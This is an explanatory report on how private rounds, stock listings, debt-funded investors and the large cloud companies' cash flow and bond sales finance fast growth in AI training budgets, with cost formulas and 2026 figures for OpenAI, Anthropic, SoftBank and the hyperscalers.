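# How fast private and sovereign capital can finance a multi-fold jump in AI training budgets

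## Training budgets and the capital behind them

An AI model learns from data through a very large calculation that runs for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models. They have improved these models partly by making the calculation bigger, which has also made it more expensive. The chips and buildings now cost far more than OpenAI or Anthropic earns in profit, so the pace of growth depends partly on how quickly outside investors, lenders, suppliers and, increasingly, states provide the money.

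A training run is the continuous computation that produces one model. A training budget is what a developer spends in a year on computing for training runs and the experiments that support them, excluding computing that serves customers. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The company that records this expenditure is often not the one that trains the model, which is one reason published AI spending figures are hard to compare.

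### What one run costs

Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations it takes. The largest run on public record is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing and finances of the industry. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert such counts into dollars with a simple formula:

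cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The computing cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours it needs multiplied by the price per chip-hour. The number of chip-hours depends on utilisation, the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9×10^14 FLOP per second. At $2 per chip-hour, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1.1 billion on H100s at 25% utilisation and about $0.7 billion at 40%.

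Counting only hardware wear and electricity, instead of a market rent, gives a lower figure. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates on that basis up to July 2026. The most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars (at 2023 prices), roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. A fair estimate for the largest known run is half a billion to a billion dollars. Developers seldom publish the size of their newest runs, so the most expensive run may well have cost more.

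That range is close to a 2024 forecast by Ben Cottier and others at Epoch AI. They projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend held, and concluded that only the best-funded organisations could then afford them. The known runs now cost close to a billion dollars, but none is clearly above it. Spending on everything other than the runs themselves has grown much larger.

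### What a developer spends in a year

Before the final run, a developer pays to run smaller trials, generate artificial training data, and train models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs were also a minority of their spending, at about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. These figures cover only three companies, and each is highly uncertain.

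A developer could make its biggest training run several times bigger without raising more money by taking chips away from experiments, though it would then learn less about what is worth running at scale. A sudden jump in the size of one run is therefore weak evidence of a jump in funding, and the yearly budget is a better measure.

OpenAI's training budget has to be estimated from several sources. The company booked $7.81 billion of research and development expense in 2024, according to the audited accounts behind Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and $19.18 billion in 2025, as TechSpot reported. Those sums include salaries. If computing made up the same share in 2025 as Denain and Wu's estimate implies for 2024, OpenAI spent about $12 billion on research and training computing in 2025. A second method gives a lower figure.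 Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which puts the 2025 total near $17 billion. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that serving customers cost $8.4 billion in 2025, which leaves between $8 billion and $9 billion for training. Sacra also gives a projection of $14.1 billion for serving customers in 2026, which would leave about $36 billion of the $50 billion for training. Because this figure combines a commitment with a projection, it is better read as planned spending than as actual spending.

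Anthropic's figures are firmer, because the company has filed to list its shares. It spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and $18.8 billion in the first nine months, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts the quarterly sum at 58% of revenue. At that rate, Anthropic would spend nearly $40 billion a year, but this includes serving customers as well as training. Epoch AI, using reporting by The Information, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. The same split today would mean a training budget of around $24 billion a year. The actual budget is probably smaller, because Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its computing bill, so customers must be using a larger share of the chips.

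AI training budgets are already growing very quickly. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's total compute spending has quadrupled each year and OpenAI's has tripled. At those rates, spending grows threefold in about a year and tenfold in about two, so a jump of either size is remarkable only if it happens much faster than that.

### Why the capital is so much larger than the cost

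Suppose a company spends $50 billion on a cluster, a large group of chips wired together to work on one problem. If the company writes it off evenly over five years, the cluster costs $10 billion a year. For a four-month training run that occupies the whole cluster, the company records a third of that annual cost, or about $3.3 billion. But it needed the full $50 billion before the run could start.

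The capital needed for a training run equals its booked cost multiplied by the life of the equipment and divided by the length of the run. With a five-year life and a four-month run, the multiplier is 15. A run ten times larger, on the same kind of chips and over the same four months, would have a booked cost of about $33 billion and need a $500 billion cluster.

A typical data centre drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The $50 billion cluster therefore draws about 1.3 gigawatts, and the $500 billion one would draw about 13. Electricity and upkeep would add only about $0.4 billion to the $3.3 billion training run.

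A developer can also enlarge a run by training for longer, which needs no extra chips. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training computing after 2018, but that trend may end around 2027. Developers would then have to use more chips on each run to keep the same pace of growth.

The table applies these rules to today's figures. It assumes a five-year life throughout and four-month runs.

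| | Today | Threefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known run, cost of computing | $0.5–1 billion | $1.5–3 billion | $5–10 billion |
| Cluster needed for that run | $7.5–15 billion | $22–45 billion | $75–150 billion |
| OpenAI's planned training budget, 2026 | $36 billion | $108 billion | $360 billion |
| Equipment needed to supply that budget | $180 billion | $540 billion | $1,800 billion |

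The last row is somewhat high because part of any computing bill pays for electricity and the owner's profit. A few companies could pay now for the cluster that a tenfold larger run needs, but a tenfold larger yearly budget at one developer would still require equipment worth more than the whole industry's annual capital expenditure on AI. Epoch AI estimated that this expenditure was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026.

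### Renting and owning

When the four-month run ends, the $50 billion cluster has more than four and a half years of use left. The developer can train the next model on it, run experiments or serve customers. That is why it is fair to charge the run only $3.3 billion, and why anyone would finance the cluster, since most of its earnings will come from this other work. If the work doesn't materialize, the owner bears the loss.

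AI developers can rent chips that another company owns. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a company created for this purpose, AI XPV Platform, which has lined up $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic has to raise far less up front because it pays roughly $7 billion a year before interest instead of buying the chips for nearly $35 billion. But lenders still had to supply the $34.5 billion, and they did so because Anthropic had promised five years of payments. Renting moves the fundraising to the owner and spreads the developer's payments over time, without making the equipment any cheaper.

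How much risk a lease transfers depends on its terms. Anthropic's newest arrangement, Anthropic Direct, is close to ownership. Partners secure the land, power and buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion before interest (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). By contrast, its agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Short-term computing has higher rates, which the company blamed for most of the fall in its profit margin in the third quarter, when such computing cost $5.0 billion, half of its computing bill.

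Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that Anthropic has contracted for about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with roughly $448 billion due before the end of 2030. Sacra puts the amount due in the twelve months after September 2026 at $69.8 billion. Most of this is for infrastructure, so Anthropic has already committed to a year of spending well above its current rate of $40 billion.

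### The stages that money passes through

A headline about AI investment can refer to any of six stages, and sums from different stages shouldn't be added together. The build-out that Epoch AI traced includes all six.

| Stage | What has happened | Anthropic's build-out |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company has stated an intention; nobody owes anything | $50 billion for US infrastructure, November 2025 |
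| Contracted | The parties have signed a purchase or a lease | Five-year lease on more than a gigawatt of chips |
| Raised | Investors or lenders have supplied the money or bound themselves to do so | $34.5 billion of debt for chips, about $15.2 billion for five data centres |
| Spent | The money has gone out to pay for equipment, buildings or computing services | About $24 billion of the chip money due out by summer 2027 |
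| Installed | The chips have power and are working | First racks arriving by August 2026 |
| Used for training | The developer has put the chips on runs and experiments | Some share of the total; customers take the rest |

The order of these stages can vary, since a developer that sells shares may hold the cash long before it signs a lease. Later stages are also not always as certain as they sound. Cape Fear Advisors count $213.8 billion of "contracted" Anthropic arrangements that either depend on a counterparty's financing, facilities or approvals, or carry a right to terminate. Lenders may still hold money that a borrower has "raised". Those behind AI XPV Platform pay out in about 16 instalments as the equipment arrives. Epoch AI allows a further one to two quarters between delivery and use.

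Double counting can also inflate the total. The $34.5 billion of debt and the lease payments that will repay it cover the same chips. Adding a developer's commitments to its landlords' borrowing counts that equipment twice, and adding the chip maker's order book counts it a third time. Only money already spent on equipment that has a building and a power connection shows how much computing is available for training.

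### Why speed matters

The computing used in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the computing each dollar buys. Hardware prices per operation fall fairly smoothly from one generation of chips to the next, and utilisation has risen by only about 10% a year in the small sample Epoch AI examined. Spending can change much faster, because a few boards and lenders can decide to double it within weeks. Training computing has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to higher spending. A sudden rise in spending can therefore push training computing well above its trend, and tracking chip prices would give little warning. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. With labour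 unchanged, three times the computing would speed progress up by a factor of about 1.6, and ten times the computing by about 2.8. The exponents are assumptions, but the paper's main conclusion, that growth in research computing explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, does not depend on their exact values.

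## Selling shares: private rounds and stock market listings

A developer that spends more than it earns has to raise cash before it can enlarge its training budget. The most direct way is to sell new shares. This money, called equity, does not have to be repaid and carries no interest, which suits a company that expects most of its profit years from now. But the existing owners end up with a smaller percentage of the company.

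A company can sell shares privately to a few dozen investors or list on a stock exchange and sell them to the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX raised about $430 billion in these two ways in 2026, counting money promised as well as money received. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also runs the Colossus AI data centres.

### How a private round works

In a private round, one or more lead investors examine the company's accounts and negotiate its valuation and the main terms. Other investors then join, and the parties sign a binding agreement that lists the conditions for payment. On the closing date, the investors wire the cash and the company issues the shares. These are usually preferred shares, whose holders get paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or shuts down. A large round can have several closings, and an investor can split its payment into instalments, called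 tranches.

OpenAI's spring round used all of these devices. On 17 December 2025, *Experts say Amazon is playing the long game* (Roytburg, 2025) described a potential Amazon investment of $10 billion. Ten weeks later, on 27 February 2026, Amazon signed up for $50 billion and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, for $30 billion. The round was first announced at $110 billion and closed on 31 March at $122 billion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI secures another $122 billion in funding* (2026). SoftBank led it with the venture firm a16z, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and others, and wealthy individuals invested more than $3 billion through their banks.

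OpenAI (2026) accurately described the $122 billion as "committed capital", since much of it had not arrived. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out three payments of $10 billion each, on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. It also gives a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, which with the $122 billion makes the post-money valuation of $852 billion.

Amazon's terms were looser. Its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that it committed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI on 31 March. It would owe the other $35 billion only once OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares in the United States. Amazon could choose to pay earlier, and the commitment would lapse at the end of 2028. GeekWire found that the public copy of the contract blacks out the milestone that could have made the whole $35 billion due on five business days' notice.

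At most $67 billion, or 55% of the round, can have arrived at closing, because $35 billion from Amazon and $20 billion from SoftBank was still to come. The share was lower if Nvidia also paid in instalments. Nvidia put in $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

Amazon paid early. It sent $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion in July, according to Shopifreaks in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026). OpenAI had not listed, and 张, in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, relays a *Financial Times* report that it had not reached the milestone either. Amazon agreed to pay in full after OpenAI renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April, which let OpenAI buy computing from Amazon more freely. The commercial relationship seems to have mattered more than the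 formal trigger, so contract conditions can be a poor guide to when the money will come.

OpenAI had received up to $112 billion by the end of July, including SoftBank's payment that month, about seven and a half months after the first reports. SoftBank had been slower to pay its previous commitment to OpenAI. It promised up to $40 billion on 31 March 2025, partly on behalf of other investors, and paid $7.5 billion that April. It did not pay the final $22.5 billion until 26 December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

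Anthropic held two private rounds in the same period. Its Series G raised $30 billion in February at a post-money valuation of $380 billion (Neowin, *OpenAI becomes a $852 billion giant with record-breaking $122B funding round*, 2026). Series H followed on 28 May, raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion, so at most $50 billion was new.

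### How a listing works

A company that wants to list in the United States usually begins by sending a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, whose staff reply with questions. The company then publishes the prospectus at least 15 days before its roadshow, a series of presentations to investors. During the roadshow, the underwriters (the banks that buy the new shares and resell them) collect orders within a price range. The company and the banks set a single price on the last evening. Trading opens the next day, and the company receives the cash shortly afterwards, when the sale closes.

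Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft on 1 June 2026, four days after it announced Series H. It filed publicly 147 days later, on 26 October, and set the price 23 days after that, on 18 November. The sale closed and the money arrived on 20 November, 172 days after the draft was submitted. Some of the 147-day confidential stage may reflect Anthropic's choice of when to list. After that stage, a company can go from a public filing to cash in under four weeks.

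Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Anthropic (2026) announced final terms of 980 million shares at $83 each, plus a 30-day option for the underwriters to buy 147 million more. The underwriters exercised the full option before the offering closed.

Press reports of the proceeds ranged from $68 billion to almost $120 billion, depending on what they counted. Anthropic (2026) reported $93.5 billion from the public sale, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. Seven strategic partners, mostly chip makers and cloud providers, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price. Anthropic therefore raised about $117.6 billion before fees. It received the full amount at closing, unlike OpenAI in March.

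The table sets the year's largest raises side by side. A dash marks a figure that is not firmly established.

| Raise | Sum | Post-money valuation | Time to first cash | Paid in at once | Part of company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, private round, March 2026 | $122 billion promised | $852 billion | 104 days from an early press report | At most 55% | 14% |
| Anthropic, Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion announced | $380 billion | — | — | 8% |
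| Anthropic, Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion announced | $965 billion | Probably under 4 months, the gap since Series G | — | 7% |
| SpaceX, listing, June 2026 | $75 billion paid, about $86 billion with extra shares | $1.77 trillion | — | 87% | 5% |
| Anthropic, listing, November 2026 | $117.6 billion paid | $1.5 trillion | 172 days from the confidential draft | 100% | 8% |
| OpenAI, private round, autumn 2026 | $11 billion paid, up to $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion | 5 to 10 weeks from the start of the effort | 55% of the reduced target | 1% so far |

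### What the owners give up

The last column of the table shows dilution, the fraction of the company that goes to the new investors:

dilution = money raised ÷ post-money valuation

Raising $117.6 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion diluted Anthropic's owners by about 8%. At February's valuation of $380 billion, raising the same sum would have diluted them by about 31% if that valuation included the new money. If it did not, the dilution would have been 24%, still three times the actual figure.

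Anthropic sold almost exactly the same fraction of itself in February and in November, but the first sale raised $30 billion and the second nearly four times as much.

The most a company can raise is the dilution its owners will accept multiplied by the post-money valuation. Owners resist heavy dilution because it reduces their claim on future profits and, if the new shares carry votes, their control. Companies gave up between 5% and 14% in the five raises they completed in 2026. If that is roughly what owners will tolerate, the size of a raise depends mainly on the valuation. At 10% dilution, a company with a post-money valuation of $380 billion can raise $38 billion, and one valued at $1.5 trillion can raise $150 billion.

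OpenAI would have to sell 8.6% of the company in new shares, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, to fund a tripling of its planned 2026 training budget to $108 billion entirely from share sales. A tenfold budget of $360 billion would require selling 29%, and the company would need the money again the following year. Revenue can cover part of such a budget, but OpenAI also has to pay for serving its customers. Share sales alone could plausibly support a threefold budget for a year or two, but not a tenfold one without a much higher valuation.

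Each raise further dilutes existing shareholders. Someone who owned 1% of Anthropic at the start of 2026 would have held about 0.79% after the two private rounds and the listing, ignoring shares issued to staff and to holders of convertible notes. Anthropic announced or received $213 billion in exchange for about a fifth of the company. Its infrastructure payments due in the twelve months after September 2026 total $69.8 billion, so the listing alone would cover about 20 months of payments at that rate.

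### When buyers refuse the price

A valuation is based on what some investors paid for a small part of a company. It doesn't guarantee that others will buy more of it at the same price, as OpenAI found in the autumn.

In September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to a summary of *Financial Times* reporting (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). By 31 October some investors had cut their commitments during a fall in AI shares, and the target was down to about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). On 6 November investors wired $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and people close to the deal expected up to $9 billion more within weeks (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

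The total since then is uncertain. CNBC put it at $15 billion on 12 November, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) repeated that figure. But the *Financial Times* still reported about $11 billion on 1 December, and said OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. The difference may be money that investors have promised but not yet paid. Kitson's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026) still described the round as hard to close on 2 December. The safest figure is therefore $11 billion paid, with no final total yet.

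Buyers objected to the price, which even after the cut was 47% above what investors had paid in March. Dilution can't have been the obstacle, because OpenAI was offering only about 2% of itself, and raising $30 billion even at March's valuation of $852 billion would have meant selling just 3.5%. OpenAI might well have raised the full $30 billion at a valuation closer to March's.

OpenAI had reasons not to lower its share price. Doing so would have reduced the paper wealth of every earlier investor and set a low starting point for the stock market listing it now plans for 2027. Some buyers may also have refused any price OpenAI would consider. One financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that no wealthy client wanted to take part, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

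Anthropic raised more than ten times as much that month, so the shortage of money was specific to OpenAI and the price of its shares. If investors doubt a company, it can run short of equity even when a rival has plenty.

### Investors who borrow to invest

SoftBank borrowed to pay for its latest investment in OpenAI, the $30 billion it promised in February. That brings its total investment to $64.6 billion, for about 13% of the company. According to SoftBank's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), five banks agreed on 27 March to lend it up to $40 billion for a year, without collateral. It was a bridge loan, to be repaid later with longer-term borrowing or asset sales, and SoftBank's largest loan in dollars, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank secures $40B bridge loan to fund its OpenAI bet* (2026).

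The borrowing didn't slow OpenAI's funding. SoftBank borrowed $10 billion on 1 April, 33 days after the parties signed, and invested it in OpenAI the same day (SoftBank, 2026, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI*). It did the same on 1 July (SoftBank, 2026, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*).

SoftBank found it harder to raise longer-term money. It sought a $6 billion margin loan secured on its OpenAI shares, but the attempt had stalled by June because lenders doubted the valuation (The American Bazaar, 2026, *SoftBank faces setback in bid for OpenAI-backed financing*). SoftBank reopened the talks in July, asking for $10 billion and offering its own guarantee (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*). It signed the two-year loan on 5 August.

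The guarantee gives the lenders a claim on SoftBank as well as on the shares, so their agreement to lend is better evidence of SoftBank's credit than of confidence in OpenAI's valuation. If the value of OpenAI's preferred shares falls sharply, SoftBank may have to post more cash or repay early, according to *软银(SFTBY.US)AI豪赌再加码！抵押OpenAI股份获百亿美元贷款* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The article also quotes an analyst at the rating agency S&P who considers Arm, a chip designer in which SoftBank holds a large stake, a sound credit and OpenAI a very fragile one. SoftBank had already arranged to borrow $20 billion against its Arm shares.

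Banks were still willing to lend to SoftBank itself. In September about 20 of them provided $11.87 billion, more than the $10 billion it had asked for, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). That brought its bond sales and loans for the year to about $37 billion. SoftBank also said it would repay the last $25.9 billion of the bridge loan on 15 September, six months early (SoftBank, 2026, *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans*). But SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on 14 September, shortly after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026.

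SoftBank's own rules limit how far this can go. It aims to keep net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times and below 35% even in an emergency. The ratio is:

loan-to-value = net debt ÷ value of holdings

The limit rises and falls with OpenAI's valuation, so equity investment funded by debt amplifies both booms and slumps in funding. When the valuation rose from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion, a 13% stake gained about $52 billion, which allows another $13 billion of debt under the 25% rule. A company already at 25% would reach 35% without further borrowing if its holdings lost 29% of their value. It would then have to sell assets or stop investing, just when OpenAI was likely to need help.

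### How much the market can absorb

Public investors bought about $180 billion of shares in SpaceX and Anthropic within six months. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Its underwriters then sold extra shares, which brought the total to $86.2 billion according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026), or $85.7 billion according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (Inquisitr, 2026). Only part of SpaceX's money will go to AI. Anthropic's sale five months later was larger, even though the Nasdaq 100 index had fallen 13% from its October peak.

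Orders for Anthropic's shares reached almost seven times the number on offer by the Sunday before pricing, and one early investor told the BBC that the figure was ten times. At the middle of the first price range, orders for seven times the 825 million shares on offer would be worth about $430 billion. That total overstates how much investors wanted to spend, because those who expect to get only a fraction of their order ask for more than they want.

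The final terms are better evidence of demand than the orders. Anthropic set its price only 6% above the top of the range and sold 19% more shares than planned, before the underwriters' option. If all $430 billion of orders had been firm, it could have charged more or sold more shares, though sellers often hold the price down so that the shares rise on the first day. Over the summer, investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion. Professional estimates in November were close to the actual price. A portfolio manager at NewEdge Wealth thought $1.2 trillion to $1.4 trillion was reasonable, and Morningstar's analyst valued the shares at $92.

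Private rounds draw on a smaller group of investors than stock market listings do. Twelve investors, including Fidelity, Sequoia, Coatue, Temasek and T. Rowe Price, are among the named backers of both OpenAI's March round and Anthropic's Series H. An investor that has already put billions into both companies may have little room for more, however capable a new model is. A listing brings in new buyers. Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of its shares for small investors, according to Richard Whittle of the University of Salford, and any fund that can hold American shares can now buy the stock.

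The next large test will be OpenAI's listing, which the company has moved to the first half of 2027. Early investors and staff usually have to keep their shares for some months after a listing, and Anthropic's may become free to sell at around the same time. Buyers would then have to absorb those shares as well as any new ones from OpenAI, and Anthropic would get none of the proceeds.

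## Cash flow and bonds of the large technology companies

The large cloud companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) own much of the computing that AI developers rent. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, they have big, profitable businesses to pay for it. They generally finance data centres first with cash from operations, which carries no interest and needs no outsider's approval. They then draw on cash reserves, which costs them only the interest the reserves were earning, though they have to keep some for emergencies. When both fall short, they sell bonds, which are tradable loans that pay interest until a set date. They usually issue new shares last, because doing so dilutes existing shareholders' ownership.

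Companies don't follow this order strictly. Microsoft sold bonds in October 2026 while its free cash flow was still positive, and Alphabet raised nearly $85 billion by selling shares in June, two months before a large bond sale.

### Capital expenditure

The four companies and Oracle, a software company with a fast-growing cloud business, spent $241 billion on capital expenditure in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard data in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. At the end of July, analysts expected them to spend $777 billion in 2026, 3.2 times the 2024 total.

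Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the large cloud companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. About 65% of Alphabet's technical spending went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres.

The table compares that quarter with the same quarter of 2025 and shows how each company's guidance (its public forecast for the year) changed. The 2025 figures are calculated from Fitzgerald's growth rates. Microsoft's latest quarterly figure comes from Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

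| | Spent, Q3 2025 | Spent, Q3 2026 | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $36 billion | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $24 billion | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $35 billion | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $19 billion | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
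| Total | $114 billion | $210 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Guidance rose about 13% at the midpoints, from $645 billion to $730 billion. All of the increase came by July. The total fell slightly in October because Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion after outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

In half a year, these companies added almost $90 billion to budgets they had already set, more than twice what OpenAI plans to spend on training in 2026. Their budgets grew much more from year to year, by 73% in 2025 and an expected 87% in 2026. On this record, companies can raise a budget already set for the year by about a tenth, and can triple their annual budgets in about two years.

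Guidance is also only a forecast. By the end of September the four companies had spent just over $515 billion. To reach the bottom of their guidance ranges, Alphabet would have to spend $63 billion in the fourth quarter and Meta $49 billion, far more than either spent in the third.

Amazon and Alphabet have both said that they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars. In July, the analysts forecast a similar total for the five companies in 2027, $1.08 trillion. They expected growth to slow to 39% that year and then almost stop, with spending staying below $1.2 trillion a year until 2030.

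### Free cash flow

Operating cash has not kept up with this spending. The large cloud companies' combined free cash flow fell 70%, from $209 billion over the four quarters to September 2025 to $62 billion over the four quarters to September 2026. Most of the fall came in the last quarter, since the four-quarter total was still $151 billion in June 2026. Another quarterly drop of the same size would make the total negative.

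Amazon's annual free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. In July, Alphabet reported negative quarterly free cash flow for the first time since it listed in 2004. It reported another negative quarter in October, at minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and the cost of stocking chips for sale. Meta had a shortfall of $2.1 billion in the third quarter, according to 정 (2026), in *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달*.

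Matt Brill, head of North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, expects the large technology companies' combined free cash flow to reach about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive again by 2029. He bases this forecast on slower growth in capital expenditure and higher operating cash flow (Brill 2026, *Who pays for the AI revolution?*). Until then, the companies will have to use reserves or raise money from investors to fund any increase in spending that exceeds the growth in their operating cash flow.

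### How a bond sale works

Rating agencies such as S&P and Moody's grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Bonds rated from AAA down to BBB− are investment grade. Microsoft is rated AAA, and Meta is rated AA−, three steps lower.

A large company keeps a standing registration with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so it doesn't need a new review for each bond sale. On the morning of a sale, its banks announce the bonds and suggest a spread, the gap between the bond's yield and that of a government bond with a similar maturity. Investors send in orders over the next few hours. If demand is strong, the banks narrow the spread, and they usually fix the final terms the same day.

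Meta sold $15 billion of dollar bonds on 3 November 2026. The next day its banks opened the order book for its first euro bonds and planned to price them that evening, according to 每经网's *Meta启动首次欧元债券发行* (2026). Investors ordered €53 billion, above the previous European corporate record of €31 billion, which the brewer AB InBev set in 2016. Meta borrowed €9 billion in six parts, at yields from 4.3% to 6.4%, and will pay about €479 million a year in interest (Rijo, 2026, *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065*).

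Meta's two sales raised more than $25 billion in two days. Issuers typically receive the cash within about a week of pricing. Alphabet, for example, had priced its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars by 12 November and was due to receive the money on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026). Anthropic's listing raised over four times as much as Meta's two sales, but took 172 days.

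### What they borrowed in 2026

Bonds paid for very little of the build-out until recently. The five companies, including Oracle, sold less than $17 billion in bonds in the American market in 2024 and $93.3 billion in 2025. In 2026 they had sold $182.0 billion by 29 October, according to Atkins (2026) in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*.

Bonds in other currencies add much more. Brill counts about $99 billion for Amazon, $80 billion for Alphabet, and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle. His figures leave out bonds sold around the end of October, including $25 billion from Microsoft, its first dollar bonds since 2017. Goldman Sachs research put those sales at $67 billion in one week and the year's total at $296 billion, according to 凤凰网's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026). The two counts agree, since Brill's four figures add up to $229 billion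 and the late-October sales bring the sum to $296 billion.

Goldman had expected bonds to cover 33% of the five companies' capital expenditure in 2026, but the share had already reached 36%. Goldman said this was because the companies' combined free cash flow was negative in the third quarter and some of them were borrowing early for 2027 in case investors became less willing to lend.

Amazon sold $37 billion of bonds on 10 March, the largest sale of the year, and another €14.5 billion the same week. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have each sold $25 billion in a single sale. Ten of the 21 largest corporate bond sales ever took place in 2026, though not all of them were for AI.

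Amazon has also borrowed from banks. In June it agreed to a $17.5 billion loan led by Citigroup (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon takes on $17.5B in new debt*), and in the autumn it announced an $80 billion credit line, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). Amazon can draw on the credit line when it chooses, and only the amount it draws should be counted as debt.

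### Ratings, holding limits and price

A credit rating affects how much interest a company pays and which investors may buy its bonds. S&P lowered its outlook on Meta from stable to negative because of the company's AI spending and the effect on cash flow (Kitson, 2026, *S&P Global cuts Meta’s outlook to 'negative' over high AI spending*). A negative outlook means S&P may downgrade the company, but Meta has kept its AA− rating for now. Microsoft's position is stronger, and Moody's affirmed its top rating in August.

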